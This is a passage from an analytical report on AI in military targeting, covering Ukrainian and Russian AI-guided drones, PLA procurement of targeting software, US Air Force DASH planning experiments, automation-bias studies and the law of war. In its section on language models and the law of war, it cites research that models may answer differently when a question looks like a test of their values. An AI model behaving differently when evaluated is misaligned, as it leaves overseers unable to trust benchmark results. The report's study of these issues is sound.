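An NDTV article seems to contradict this history. Citing a 2024 New York Times report, it says that the version of Maven on trial in Ukraine was deliberately left unable to deliver precise targeting data. The Ukrainians may have had a reduced version while American officers used the full one and passed on coordinates. Officials may also have told the Times less in 2024 than they did a year later.

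### Drones that steer the last few hundred metres

Delta and the software that steers drones are separate systems, though articles about AI in Ukraine often describe them as one. Delta is decision support software that marks things on a screen, and people decide whether to send a drone. Self-steering drones carry a small computer that runs other software to control the flight. Much of the demand for this software comes from jamming, since a pilot who loses the video link near the target will probably miss.

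NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a drone made by The Fourth Law and used by dozens of Ukrainian units. Its onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres. In such drones, image recognition software compares what the camera sees with stored examples, and the software adjusts the motors to keep the drone heading for the object. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* notes that Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets because these models fit on cheap chips and can be retrained quickly when conditions change.

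Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that this kind of technology can navigate, choose a target, or fly towards one without a human. These are very different abilities. If a pilot picks out a truck and the software flies the last 500 metres to it, a person has chosen the target and the software has only taken over the flying. If the pilot instead sends the drone to a stretch of road and the software picks a truck, the drone is an autonomous weapon because it selected its own target, though the attack would look the same from the ground.

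The ministry's descriptions fit both. It insists that a person makes the final decision to engage. But in June 2026 it said that the AI on drones attacking Russian supply lines "automatically designates the target" when striking an air-defence position, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026). The statements are compatible if a commander approves a strike on a particular launcher and the software then finds that launcher at the end of the flight. They are much harder to reconcile if the commander approves only a type of target, because then nobody has looked at the object the drone hits. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, an expert describes something close to the second case, in which an operator guides the drone to the right area and the drone then searches for the target by itself.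 He considers full autonomy too risky because an error on a long flight could endanger civilians or friendly troops.

The same uncertainty surrounds the Hornet, an American-made drone that attacks convoys in Russian-held territory. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* could not establish what part AI plays in the decision to strike, and the manufacturer declined to comment on how the drone flies.

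"Automatic targeting allows us to capture less than half of the targets, not more," Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said in a March 2026 article carried by Air Force Times. He attributed this to camouflage. He had little reason to understate the technology, since his company is working to give drones more autonomy. His figure is an estimate rather than a test result, and he didn't specify the number of targets or the conditions.

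It also doesn't disprove the ministry's 70 percent figure. Avengers analyses video sent back from drones and can run on much larger computers than a small attack drone can carry. Matviyuk's total may also include hidden vehicles that the ministry's test left out. Still, the gap matters for moving from recommending targets to attacking them automatically. An analyst may spot a gun under a net that Avengers misses, but a drone that has lost its link has no analyst, so it may fly past the gun or select something easier to recognise, such as a decoy. The ministry claims that its software can tell decoys from real equipment but has published no error rate for this.

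Matviyuk said that at Aero Center the operator always gives the command for the final strike, to protect civilians. That rule works only if the operator still has a picture or gives the command before the link fails. Matviyuk thinks automatic targeting suits large offensives in which vehicles are in the open.

### Russian systems

Much less is known about Russia's equivalents, and nearly all of it comes from Russian manufacturers or from Ukraine. The main public source on a Russian counterpart to Delta is Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, who told the New York Times that Russia was developing one and that Ukraine retained an edge. The newspaper doesn't name the system or describe how it works. Russian forces clearly pass drone sightings to their guns somehow, but it isn't clear whether AI detects or ranks the targets.

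*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, published by the Institute for the Study of War in June 2025, reports that Russian developers had announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that steers itself to a target its operator has chosen. The developers claim that it can fly without satellite navigation or a link to the pilot, using stored maps and image recognition. As they describe it, the drone works much like Ukraine's last-stage guidance. The announcement doesn't show how many reached the front or how often they hit their targets.

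Ukrainian analysts have also examined the wreckage of a Shahed, an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone. They found a thermal camera and an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer that can run image-recognition models. Ukrainska Pravda's *New Shahed drone with AI thermal targeting discovered in Ukraine* (2025) concludes that the drone can identify targets autonomously. United24 Media's *Russia deploys upgraded Shahed drones with Nvidia AI and Western tech* says only that the computer is "believed to enable" target recognition. The parts are solid evidence that the drone was built to process images on board. But the same computer could match the ground below to a stored map, which would help the drone navigate to fixed coordinates without choosing a target.

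In July 2026, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones hammer Russian supply lines* described the Gerbera Seeker, an AI attack version of a cheap Russian drone that had served mainly as a decoy, scout or relay. It has a range of about 600 kilometres. Citing an assessment by Hudson, a Washington think tank, the article reports an allegation by Ukraine's Defence Intelligence that Russian units have orders to use the Gerbera Seeker and other systems against fuel stations and civilian vehicles near the front. If such a drone hit a civilian bus, Ukrainian investigators couldn't tell from the wreckage alone whether it had recognised the bus and attacked it as ordered or mistaken it for a military truck. They would need the drone's software, its video or the order itself.

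## China's military AI as seen through procurement records

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have asked companies for software that finds and tracks targets, but there is no confirmed case of Chinese forces using such software in combat. In the American, Israeli and Ukrainian cases, officials have boasted, insiders have complained, and journalists have compared both with the results of strikes. Almost none of this is available for the PLA. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that the PLA displayed drones and unmanned vehicles at a parade in September 2025. A parade doesn't show what software picks the targets, however. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* concludes that nobody can accurately measure how far AI has spread through the force because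 reliable information is too scarce.

Outsiders therefore read what Chinese officers write about future wars, what PLA units ask to buy, and what Chinese researchers publish.

### More than 9,000 requests

The purchasing notices are the most concrete of these. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, analysed more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. A request for proposals, or tender, describes what a buyer wants and invites companies to bid. Probasco is the CSET researcher who compared the Maven Smart System (MSS) with the targeting cell of 2003.

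The team selected the notices from a larger collection using a list of keywords and a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which judged whether each notice was related to AI. The model also translated them. The researchers checked a sample of its work, then read a large subset of the notices and consulted the Chinese originals.

The study's 9,000 procurement notices include any that might involve AI, hardware that could run it, or the collection and labelling of data, so some are for virtual-reality equipment and factory robots. The study gives no totals by function, because some notices are too vague to classify and others cover several tasks. We therefore can't use it to count the targeting programs the PLA wanted.

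Most of the targeting requests concern the first three steps of the US kill chain, but a few examples touch the later ones.

| Step | Examples of what PLA units asked for |
|---|---|
| Find | Software that recognises submarines in sonar data or spots camouflaged people |
| Fix | Programs that combine satellite photographs, radar images and video to identify an object |
| Track | Software that follows a moving target across several cameras, or works out a satellite's orbit |
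| Target | Planning aids for commanders, and a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles |
| Engage | Help for missiles in telling a target from background clutter, and better homing for torpedoes |
| Assess | Algorithms that measure structural damage in panoramic drone images |

The many requests about submarines fit a known worry, since American submarines are harder to detect than Chinese ones and could matter greatly in a war over Taiwan. Beyond the battlefield, some units wanted software that predicts unrest or political tension from news, social media and business data.

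Translation makes targeting software harder to identify because the Chinese word 目标 can mean either a target to attack or an object, and 目标检测 is the ordinary engineering term for object detection. Probasco and colleagues warn about this ambiguity in the requests about space, which are short. They classed a request as targeting if it mentioned a "target" or described a system for finding and tracking specific objects, and they judged unclear cases by signs such as the data quality required. This rule is sensible, but it probably counts some ordinary surveillance software as targeting.

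Later notices include requests for language models. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes an August 2025 notice in which a PLA unit sought a system built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to translate, extract information, answer questions, draft documents, and analyse flight paths and images. Many of these functions resemble those listed in Palantir's documentation for MSS. Another unit wanted DeepSeek in a command system for a group of unmanned vehicles. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which are subject to US export controls, for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. Sixteen chips are enough for a research group but not for a platform with 100,000 users. McFaul and Bresnick argue for tighter limits on chip exports but concede that the notices don't support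 comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted.

### From a wish to a working system

In some notices, the PLA asks for cameras that can identify a person from the side of the face, at an angle of 60 degrees, with up to 97 percent accuracy. That figure is the buyer's requirement, not a measurement of how accurate Chinese facial recognition is, and possibly no company has met it.

A PLA tender shows what a unit wanted, when it wanted it and sometimes what it would pay. Companies then bid, the PLA chooses a winner, the winner delivers a product, and testers accept or reject it. Units still have to receive the product and learn to use it before any officer can apply it to a target. Any claim about these later stages based on the tender alone is an inference.

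Most of the requests are for small sums, and their deadlines are often only three to six months. Probasco and colleagues therefore think many of them are trial purchases and that the PLA expects little from each one. They found no request for a major weapon system. By comparison, the US contract for Maven has a ceiling of more than $1 billion.

CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* found 2,857 AI-related contract award notices from the same two years. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, of which only 338 won more than one, which is consistent with many small trials. There were fewer than a third as many awards as requests, but the share of requests that led to a contract may be higher, because the PLA may not publish every award and a single contract may cover several requests.

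Public tenders can also understate what the PLA has. The study excludes classified requests, and the PLA published the requests in the study largely to attract companies that hadn't worked with it before. State-owned firms and research institutes with long military ties still lead in AI-related awards, and the most sensitive work may never appear in public. Readers also can't easily check the study, because the notices are no longer online. The team gives no references to individual notices, citing their sensitivity, but it does invite questions.

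Company websites need similar caution. BladeAI, a start-up in Shaanxi province, published a simulated attack on Taiwan that begins with an early-warning radar and estimates that China could neutralise much of the island's defences in 48 hours. The headline of Antena 3's article relaying The Telegraph's report, *China a folosit inteligența artificială pentru a simula invadarea Taiwanului* ("China used artificial intelligence to simulate the invasion of Taiwan"), credits the simulation to China, though a private firm made it. BladeAI had also advertised the sale of its target-identification module to a PLA academy, then removed every reference to it, perhaps because the sale was real and sensitive or because the company had exaggerated.

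### "Intelligentized" warfare

The PLA is modernising in three ways at once, which Chinese leaders call mechanization (better machines), informatization (networks and data) and intelligentization (AI). *中国軍が猛進する｢智能化戦争｣と新たに掲げる第3の作戦｢控制戦｣の実態*, an article in the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai, likens informatization to the American idea of network-centric warfare. It traces the first official use of "intelligentized warfare" to China's 2019 defence white paper, which said that such warfare was beginning to appear.

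No Chinese law or white paper defines the term. The best-known definition comes from Li Minghai, a senior colonel at the PLA's National Defence University, who describes integrated warfare that uses intelligent weapons and matching tactics, supported by networked devices, in every domain from land and sea to cyberspace and "cognition" (what people perceive and believe). This definition is broad enough to cover both a program that recognises tanks and a propaganda campaign.

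Chinese writers differ on how much AI should decide. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, found them expecting "human-machine collaborative decision making", in which AI takes command and makes decisions alongside officers. In August 2026 Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote in the journal China Military Science that algorithms should produce optimal plans and that AI should automate decisions in real time, according to InternetUA's *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* ("Chinese military confirms the leading role of artificial intelligence in future wars"). Other scholars in the same journal proposed a more limited role, in which algorithms help commanders process information and draw up plans.

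*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers related to the PLA. It finds that the PLA intends to improve its kill chains by building AI into each part, combining information across domains, getting multiple agents to work together, and moving data better. Most of these aims resemble the Pentagon's aims for CJADC2.

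### Maven in the PLA Daily

On 12 October 2026 the PLA Daily, the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, published two articles on AI in foreign armies. One, from China Military Online, is *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* ("The US military uses the Maven system to drive its intelligent transformation"), by Zhang Xiaojun and Li Lin. It gives a broadly accurate history of Maven.

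Zhang and Li then credit Maven with more than the public evidence supports. In the Venezuela raid, they write, it told military from civilian targets in a crowded city and achieved "autonomous dispatch" through a command platform at sea. In Iran it supposedly screened more than 1,000 key targets, cut the kill chain to minutes, and automatically assessed damage and planned second strikes. They cite "foreign media" without naming any. The better-sourced accounts of the raid don't name MSS, and in the Pentagon's demonstration a person judges the result of a strike. The 1,000 figure for Iran may be the number of targets struck on the first day, not the number screened. Zhang and Li may have believed American publicity, though describing Maven as formidable also helps the case for building a Chinese equivalent.

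Zhang and Li say that recognition becomes less accurate under jamming, among buildings and against camouflage, that storing secret data in one place is a security risk, and that too much output may overload commanders. They also say that allies' data laws make sharing intelligence across borders fragile. The accuracy problem agrees with Manson's reporting on how badly Maven's models did in unfamiliar conditions. Zhang and Li say these problems emerged in tests and operational use but name no test.

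The second article, *人工智能重塑现代战争指挥保障体系* ("Artificial intelligence reshapes the command-support system of modern war"), is by Li and Ji (2026) of the National Defence University. It discusses Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Lavender and Russia's Svod, which puts drone and satellite intelligence on a shared map. It even gives the budget of a Japanese project, about 100 million yen, but it mentions no Chinese system.

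### Level with the United States, or far behind?

The CSET team makes the strongest careful case that China has caught up, arguing in Foreign Affairs in March 2026 that the PLA's AI drive is further along than most observers assume. That is well short of claiming parity, and the team writes that it has no information on how well the systems perform. Matching MSS would require a platform on which many headquarters share data every day, but the tenders show hundreds of separate experiments, which is closer to the fragmentation MSS was meant to fix. China could have a classified equivalent, but the National Bureau of Asian Research reports that PLA researchers themselves think AI-enabled command is far off.

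Probasco and colleagues accept that China trails in the most advanced AI models and that its state defence companies have struggled to develop the technology the PLA needs. But they warn that the American lead in models doesn't guarantee a lead in military use. Recognising a ship takes labelled pictures of the right ships in the right weather rather than the most advanced language model, and the PLA can photograph the waters around Taiwan every day in peacetime. China is also a leader in facial recognition, and a unit that wants a language model can download one from DeepSeek.

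Published research settles little about China's military AI. Kong (2026), in *China touts AI ‘brain’ to speed up satellite targeting*, reports on a research system that its Chinese developers say shortens satellite analysis and gets past obstacles without human help. Jiao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Review of intelligent recommendation methods for operational scheme*, compare ways for software to recommend battle plans. They find that traditional methods rely too much on assumptions and expert judgement, while faster search-based methods handle uncertainty poorly. The journal received the review in October 2023, more than two years before publishing it.

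Relying on paperwork would also have misled observers of the American program. In early 2018, a reader of Maven's records could have learned that the software had reached Somalia, but not that the operators there had unplugged it. Contracts to maintain one system at several theatre commands and train its users would be better evidence about China, as would timestamped footage of an exercise. Without these, the public record supports only the narrower claim that the PLA wants much of what MSS does and is trying to buy prototypes of the parts.

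### Chinese doubts about data and command

The PLA Daily repeatedly promises that people will stay in charge. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of its articles from January 2018 to June 2026. The number stating that the human commander keeps final authority or responsibility rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period, so the number of articles making this promise grew only slightly faster than coverage of the topic. The writers usually argue that only a person can bear responsibility for war.

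Chinese officials say much the same abroad. Xinhua's *Çin Savunma Bakanlığı* ("Chinese Defence Ministry") reports that Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesman, said in March 2026 that all weapons must remain under human control, while criticising the United States. China took a similar position in a 2021 paper for UN weapons talks, according to Global Times' *AI's unbound sprint demands governance with purpose*. Neither statement explains how a Chinese officer would check a machine's proposal.

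PLA scholar Wang Ronghui argues that working with machines makes a force more efficient but that winning takes human initiative and creativity, according to Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026). Teachers at the National University of Defense Technology want to rebuild an AI course around the steps of the kill chain because the present lessons lack combat realism, Tiền Phong's *Trung Quốc dạy cách đưa AI vào kịch bản tác chiến* ("China teaches how to put AI into combat scenarios") reports. The course would similarly teach that AI only supports decisions, and that skewed data, changes in the environment and cyberattacks can defeat it.

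The CSET team suspects that China's leaders hope AI will do more than support commanders. It believes they don't fully trust the chain of command and may want AI to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. The purges have made the shortage of experience worse. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department. Five of the six members whom Xi Jinping appointed to the commission in 2022 are now gone. Lim finds almost no support in the PLA Daily for replacing commanders' judgement with software, but the newspaper prints only what the PLA authorises, so it can't show what officers privately think.

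Its writers do discuss bad data. Lim counted 77 articles on AI and data quality in 2025, up from nine in 2018, including warnings that a model trained on skewed data may direct fire at secondary targets. Mentions of fabricated data rose from six in all of 2025 to 24 in the first half of 2026. Disciplinary rules from the end of 2025 also condemn "fabricated training results". But Lim found no article arguing that officers who fear a purge may submit false reports that military AI would then learn from. The writers may not see the connection or may not be free to publish it.

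The danger depends on the kind of software. A program that recommends which missile battery should fire relies on commanders to report honestly on the readiness of their launchers, but a program that recognises ships in satellite images doesn't.

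## Experiments that compare human and machine planning

Armed forces rarely publish trials that compare their targeting software with the people it is meant to help, though the US Air Force has published more than most. Since April 2025 it has run a series of short experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during an air battle, plan by themselves and then with software that programmers have just written for them. Whenever officials have given figures, the software has been much faster. They have released less about the quality of its plans, and nothing about how often people accepted bad ones. The best evidence on that question comes from two survey experiments, neither of which tested serving officers.

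### Three rounds in 2025

The Air Force divides battle management into 52 decisions, and each of the first three rounds dealt with one, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). Each round lasted two weeks. Programmers from several companies, which the Air Force doesn't name, worked alongside an Air Force team in a Las Vegas office. They wrote code, let the crews try it in simulated air battles, and revised it.

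In the first round, American and Canadian battle managers had to decide which actions were possible, allowed and desirable when something appeared on the battlefield. The options included attacks, rescues and supply deliveries. Henley (2025) explains in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that the crews first worked through a scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. Since the software always came second, practice may explain part of the sevenfold improvement, but probably not all of it.

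In the second round, in July 2025, the software ranked the weapons available to destroy a target that somebody had already identified. In the third, in September, it had to produce a complete plan, such as a bomber's route and the refuelling and surveillance the bomber would need. British crews joined that round.

Deb Henley, who works in public affairs for the Air Force wing that ran the experiments, has written the wing's account of every round. The table uses only figures from those accounts.

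| Round | Task | Speed | Number of options | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide what to do about an object | Teams with software decided seven times faster | Three times as many valid solutions | Software errors "on par" with human ones |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose a weapon for a target | Software answered in under ten seconds | 30 times as many as people alone | Software "on par" with people; one program about 70% valid |
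| DASH 3, September 2025 | Produce a complete plan | Software under a minute, people about 19 minutes | Not given | Best software 97% viable, people typically 48% |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | One captain's team did five or six jobs in the time of one | Not given | Not given |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommend actions and produce plans | Not given | Not given | Not given |

### Eight seconds and sixteen minutes

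The most quoted DASH figures come not from Henley's accounts but from Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team that leads the series. At a conference in September 2025, he told reporters that in the second round AI had produced ten plans in "roughly eight seconds", while people had produced three in about 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) divided the number of plans by the time and concluded that AI was 400 times faster. Comparing only the time each side took to deliver its set of plans gives a factor of 120.

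Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, gave DefenseScoop a third figure, saying the machines had made recommendations sixteen times faster. One airman in the same round said the job had taken his crew about ten minutes without the software. These numbers can't all measure the same thing, because if software that answers in under ten seconds is sixteen times faster than people, the people must have needed less than three minutes. Perhaps Ohlund timed the whole job, including the minutes a person spends choosing among the options. That would be the more useful measurement, because an order can't go out until somebody has chosen.

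Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* reports that in the second round, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No crew could read them all. The officers saw a ranked list, so the quality of the top few entries mattered much more than the number of solutions, and the Air Force hasn't published a figure for that quality.

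General Claude said that some of the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* relays his example of a program that proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. "Hallucination" usually means that a language model has made something up, but here the software seems to have left something out. That may be harder to catch, since a plan that omits the weather looks much like a plan for a clear day. The general blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks, and said a real system would take longer to develop.

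His remarks don't contradict the official finding that the software was about as accurate as people, because people make unworkable plans too. Henley adds that a single change to one program would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. That is encouraging, but the improvement is only an estimate.

### A best program and a typical officer

The strongest claim for the software came from the third round. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, quotes Ohlund as saying that the best programs reached "97% viability and tactical validity". People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable.

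The comparison is between the best software and typical people. Seven teams took part, and an Air Force buyer would want to know how the median program or the best crew did. Henley doesn't say who judged the plans or whether the judges knew which ones came from software.

The operators' 48 percent is at least as surprising as the software's 97 percent, because they were trained and about half of their plans still failed. One possible reason is that plans in this round could use space and cyber capabilities as well as aircraft. In the previous round, Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger had told DefenseScoop that he didn't have the training to make full use of other services' systems. If that was common, the software was competing with people working partly outside their own field. The result is then a good argument for such software, because a battle manager in a large war might have to use unfamiliar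 systems such as a Navy destroyer or an Army missile battery. It is weaker evidence that software plans better than people who know the equipment. A team with one expert from each service would have been a harder test.

The 97 percent figure also does not show that the programmers had fixed the weather problem. The simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers manually announced effects such as a closed airfield. The software may have handled those announcements well, but nobody tested it on a live forecast.

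Henley reports that the team saw no hallucinations during the round. Ohlund added that the risk remains, particularly with language models that haven't learned military jargon. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Her description suggests that the best results came from people repairing the software's drafts. Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, told the Dayton Daily News, in *Air Force advances AI tools*, that teams of people and machines would outperform either working alone. The published figures don't test this, because for the third round they cover the software's plans and the people's plans but not the repaired ones.

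### The 2026 rounds

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three tasks in an experiment called MASH. One company's program proposed actions, another's matched weapons to them, and a third's built the plan. According to Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Captain Adam Sochia said his team could now do five or six jobs in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. By then the team had also had a week of practice, and the developers sat behind the operators and changed the software in response to their comments.

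In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management experiment* (2026), Ohlund said that the analysis was still under way and that early trends resembled those in the previous rounds. A figure for viability would be especially useful here, because a mistake by the first program can pass to the other two.

The latest round took place in July 2026, according to a photo caption in the official account, Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (U.S. Air Force, 2026). Crews again worked with and without the companies' software while researchers measured their performance. The account includes praise from officers but none of the measurements.

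### Why a good program can make people careless

If 97 percent of the plans from the third round's best program were viable, about one in 33 would fail. An officer who used the program every day and checked the first 30 plans carefully might well find nothing wrong, and might understandably check the next one less carefully.

Automation bias can lead people to fail to act because the machine gave no warning, or to act on a warning that was wrong. In 2003, Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people in two accidents after failures in the system's automated tracking and its method of telling friend from foe. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) note in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* that the crews' established practice was to default to the automated settings.

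Their study, published in final form in 2024, is the largest experiment on the subject in a military setting. It tested about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Each person saw pictures of aircraft and used features such as the shape of the tail to decide whether they belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. Participants did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real ones with a limit of ten or seven seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden.

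In most rounds the participants then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and randomly made the advice right or wrong. Participants could keep or change their answer.

Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment changed their answers 23 percent of the time. The main result is that the rate varied with how much people already knew about AI. In the researchers' statistical model, people with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

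Some of the advice was right, so the 25 percent figure can include changes of answer that were not mistakes. The fall to 16 percent is based on few people, because three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on an index of AI background whose highest value was about 0.9, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. The differences are also modest, so training a force in AI might reduce the problem but wouldn't remove it.

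### Cadets at West Point

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university.

The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public. Kahn and colleagues give the rates as 6.5 and 11.6 percent in one place and 14 and 23 percent in another, probably because they counted different sets of rounds, but the ratio is similar. The cadets followed an adviser described as thoroughly tested nearly twice as often as one still in testing, and whether the adviser was a person or a machine made almost no difference. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the answer, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9 percent of trials, and the researchers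 conclude that cadets were less prone to this.

They suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference, but concede that they can't prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 percent, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing lose little by taking advice. The earlier study also found that people who did well in practice changed their answers less often. If skill explains the difference, cadets would resist bad advice about aircraft but might not resist it on a task they found hard, and the 48 percent from the third DASH round suggests that complete battle plans are such a task.

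The cadets in the experiment were not serving officers and had never approved a strike. They earned a small course bonus for taking part. The DASH crews included serving officers, but the Air Force hasn't published how often they accepted bad plans. Kahn and colleagues describe existing behavioural research on automation bias in military settings as limited.

People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of Iran Air Flight 655, which the Vincennes shot down after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as a civilian airliner. The War Zone mentions a fighter pilot who switched off an AI assistant during Pentagon research tests several years ago because he was convinced it would endanger him.

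### Language models and the law of war

Researchers have also begun to test whether language models obey the law of war when they choose targets. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) compares how well models in simulated conflicts follow the legal rules on what forces may attack, and how much harm to civilians they tolerate. The second comparison draws on the non-combatant casualty value, a term from military doctrine for a limit on the civilian deaths that a strike may be expected to cause. Israeli officers described such a limit for suspected junior militants in Gaza. *WARBENCH* (2026) puts leading commercial models through "extreme situational stress tests", partly to look for blind spots about international law.

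Simulations make breaches easy to count because the designers decide which buildings are civilian. In a real war, much of the argument is about which buildings are civilian. A model that refused every strike on something labelled "school" could still approve one on a school that an analyst had labelled a headquarters. Results for commercial models also may not carry over to military versions, because Anthropic, for example, trained Claude Gov to handle requests that its ordinary models had refused.

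*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) states a further difficulty in its title. If models do give different answers when a question looks like a test of their values, a good benchmark score is a poor guide to what the same model would recommend to a targeting cell.

### From a Las Vegas office to a war

The DASH results come from simulated battles lasting 45 minutes to an hour. The organisers deliberately kept the crews busy, but the crews were not worn down by weeks of shifts, and no enemy was jamming the data or using decoys. Even so, the companies struggled to combine data from different sources, and Captain Steven Mohan told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message. A unit at war would have more of these problems and probably no programmer on hand.

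The tasks also left out target identification, the part of the kill chain where the worst known errors happen. In the second round, the software received a target that had already been identified. If a vehicle full of farm labourers had been wrongly identified as a target, the software could have chosen a suitable weapon and the judges would have had no reason to mark the plan as invalid, because viability meant only that a plan would work.

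Some of the conditions put the software at a disadvantage. Its developers had two weeks to build it, and the operators had very little training with it. A program developed for two years should do better than these prototypes, so the experiments could easily understate, as well as overstate, what AI will be able to do.

The Air Force seems to recognize that its early scenarios were too clear-cut. After the July 2026 round, Ohlund said the experiments were moving beyond "simple, reactive scenarios" to ambiguous problems in which "there is no perfect answer". These problems are more realistic but will be much harder to score, so a figure like 97 percent may become meaningless.

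### What happens to the time saved

Supporters of the software argue it gives people more time to think. Captain Dennis Williams, a Canadian who took part in the third round, said AI frees time for "the human aspects of warfare", and Frost says a well-designed team frees an operator's "cognitive resources". Critics warn that faster planning will instead raise the pace of operations until the people in charge do little more than accept what appears on the screen.

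Both can be right, depending on who sets the deadline. Suppose a missile launcher will drive off in 20 minutes. A crew that needs 19 minutes to make a plan has one minute left to consider the nearby houses. If software makes the plan in one minute, the crew has 19. The enemy sets the deadline here, so faster planning leaves more time for judgement. The same is true in air defence, where the incoming missile's arrival sets the limit.

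If the software lets one officer deal with eight launchers at once, each gets two and a half minutes, including planning. When a force is attacking from a list, its commanders decide how many targets to take on and can use the saved time to take on more. Officials present this as a benefit. Ohlund said the second round's results would let commanders "execute multiple kill chains simultaneously", and Sochia's five or six jobs in the time of one mean about 8 to 12 minutes for each instead of 50 or 60. Most of the time saved may have been clerical work, in which case nothing was lost, but Sochia didn't say which parts of the work were cut.

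The best-known example of time pressure, the reported 20-second checks on people whom Lavender had marked, is disputed. Kahn and colleagues think it was probably wrong to report that officers had only seconds to decide on a strike, and that the software's use reflected the levels of confidence that commanders had accepted. They argue that, in general, automation bias is a matter of human error and training, unless standing procedures tell people to follow the software without thinking. This is a fair defence of the software, but it is less reassuring about armies, because a commander who asks for 100 targets a day can discourage long checks without a written procedure.

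The experiments provide little evidence about the effects of haste. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time but also hid more of the aircraft, so the shorter time may not have been the cause.

The Air Force could test the question directly. Its researchers already record the workload of DASH crews, and Horowitz and Kahn have shown how to insert wrong advice into a task. Organisers could plant a few bad plans among the good ones and count how many the crews caught when handling one target, and then six. If the crews caught as many with six, the supporters would have a strong case. If they caught fewer, commanders would know roughly how many bad plans they were accepting in exchange for the extra speed.

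## Rules that apply to software that recommends targets

No treaty deals specifically with software that recommends targets. Armed forces that use it must follow their own internal rules and the general law of armed conflict, which applies to an attack however staff prepared it. Most new proposals in Washington and at the United Nations concern autonomous weapons, so they have little effect on systems like the Maven Smart System (MSS) or the Gospel, where a person approves each strike.

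### What the law requires before an attack

The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 48 sets out the rule of distinction, which allows forces to direct operations only against military objectives. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks. It also contains the rule of proportionality, which prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

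Article 57, on precautions, requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must also choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and cancel the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military.

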